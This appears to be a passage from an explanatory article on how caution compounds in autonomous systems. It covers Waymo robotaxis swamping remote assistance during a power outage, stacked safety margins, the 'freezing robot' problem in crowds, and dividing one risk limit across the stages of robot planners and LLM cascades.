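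Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the delays added to congestion.

Each request may have been sensible by itself, but the same event made the cars uncertain, so their requests arrived together. Suppose a team can answer 1,200 requests an hour and normally receives 600. If a power cut raises the number to 1,800, then after an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait half an hour. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few people when the cars most need help.

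Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire. Some of Waymo's cars also blocked one another. A comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

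During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo later announced an update that would let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo therefore responded to the excess of requests for help partly by making the cars request help less often. Whether that is safe depends on how often the answers had changed what the cars did.

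### People who tire of questions

Frequent questions may also tire the people who answer them. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If the person in the kitchen experiment had answered one question in ten carelessly, the share of right plans could have fallen from 87% to about 80%, below the target. People may well become careless when most questions don't change the outcome, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. Measuring how quickly someone tires of a robot's questions would require an experiment lasting weeks.

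### Margins on top of margins

Safety margins can also add up to more caution than anyone intended. Suppose a robot's perception, prediction and control modules each have a position error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. To keep its own module's risk at 5%, each team adds a margin of 1.64 standard deviations, or 0.49 m. The planner sums the three margins and keeps the robot 1.48 m away from people.

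If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is 0.3 × √3 = 0.52 m, and a margin of 0.85 m would be enough for a 5% risk. The planner's larger margin reduces the risk to about 0.2%, which is lower than required. A robot 0.6 m wide would then need a gap of 3.6 m between two people instead of 2.3 m, so it would not pass through a 3 m gap. The planner needs to add the margins in full only if all three errors tend to point in the same direction.

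*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) proves that larger margins can never shorten a robot's planned time to its goal. Its planner therefore uses a more accurate but more compute-intensive predictor where this improves safety most, which makes the margins there smaller.

When a robot's surroundings are complex enough, as they can be in a dense crowd, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

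Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty in the predictions has little to do with the problem, even though the areas where each person might go can together cover the whole floor. If a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards a robot that predicts their paths perfectly but assumes that they will ignore it, the robot still finds no gap. In reality, someone would probably step aside. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise reports that even perfect predictions of individuals don't solve the problem if the robot has no model of how people and robots make room for each other.

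Smaller margins may therefore get a robot through a moderately busy corridor, but not a packed one. *Frozone* (2020) steers the robot away early from areas where it would be likely to freeze. It is meant only to make freezing rarer in crowds of up to about one person per square metre, because above a certain density a robot can hardly avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

### Sharing one risk limit

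Setting one risk limit for the whole system and dividing it among the stages is better than letting every team choose its own margin. If a task has five stages and may fail at most 10% of the time, each stage can have a limit of 2%. The chance that at least one stage fails is never more than the sum of their individual chances, so the total stays within 10%, however the errors are related. As with calibration, each stage has to meet its limit in the assembled system.

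The calculation is different when only one stage produces the answer. In a cascade of language models, a small model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a larger one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) limits how many wrong answers each stage contributes to the total. For example, a cascade might be allowed up to 50 wrong answers in 1,000 questions. The first model answers 600 questions and may get 20 wrong, the second answers 300 and may also get 20 wrong, and the last answers 100 and may get 10 wrong. This allows the last model, which gets the hardest questions, to be wrong 10% of the time. If every model had to keep its own error rate below 5%, the last one would have to refuse more questions.

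*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows that when every stage in a chain must succeed, dividing the total error allowance equally among the stages gives the best guaranteed success rate. This result requires each stage's error limit to hold whenever all earlier stages have succeeded, which ordinary calibration of each stage doesn't ensure. The advantage of an equal split is very small. With a total allowance of 10% and two stages, an equal split guarantees 90.25% success, while a split of 9% and 1% guarantees 90.09%. Designers can therefore give most of the allowance to the stage where caution is most burdensome.

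*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) tested three ways of dividing a total risk limit of 22% among four future moments. Allowing more risk at later moments made the margins there smaller, which is useful because predictions are usually least certain far ahead. But the actual risk averaged only about 6% with all three splits, so they were all still more cautious than the limit required, probably because errors at neighbouring moments overlap and because the method allows for having few examples.

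The alternative is to calibrate the system as a whole, as Ren and colleagues did by scoring each task by its weakest step. This accounts for related errors because the examples already contain them. But the examples must come from the complete system, and engineers have to collect new ones whenever a change to any part affects the scores. A single cut-off also doesn't show which part causes most of the uncertainty. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) divides the uncertainty of a two-stage system between its stages, so that engineers can repair the worse one without retraining both.
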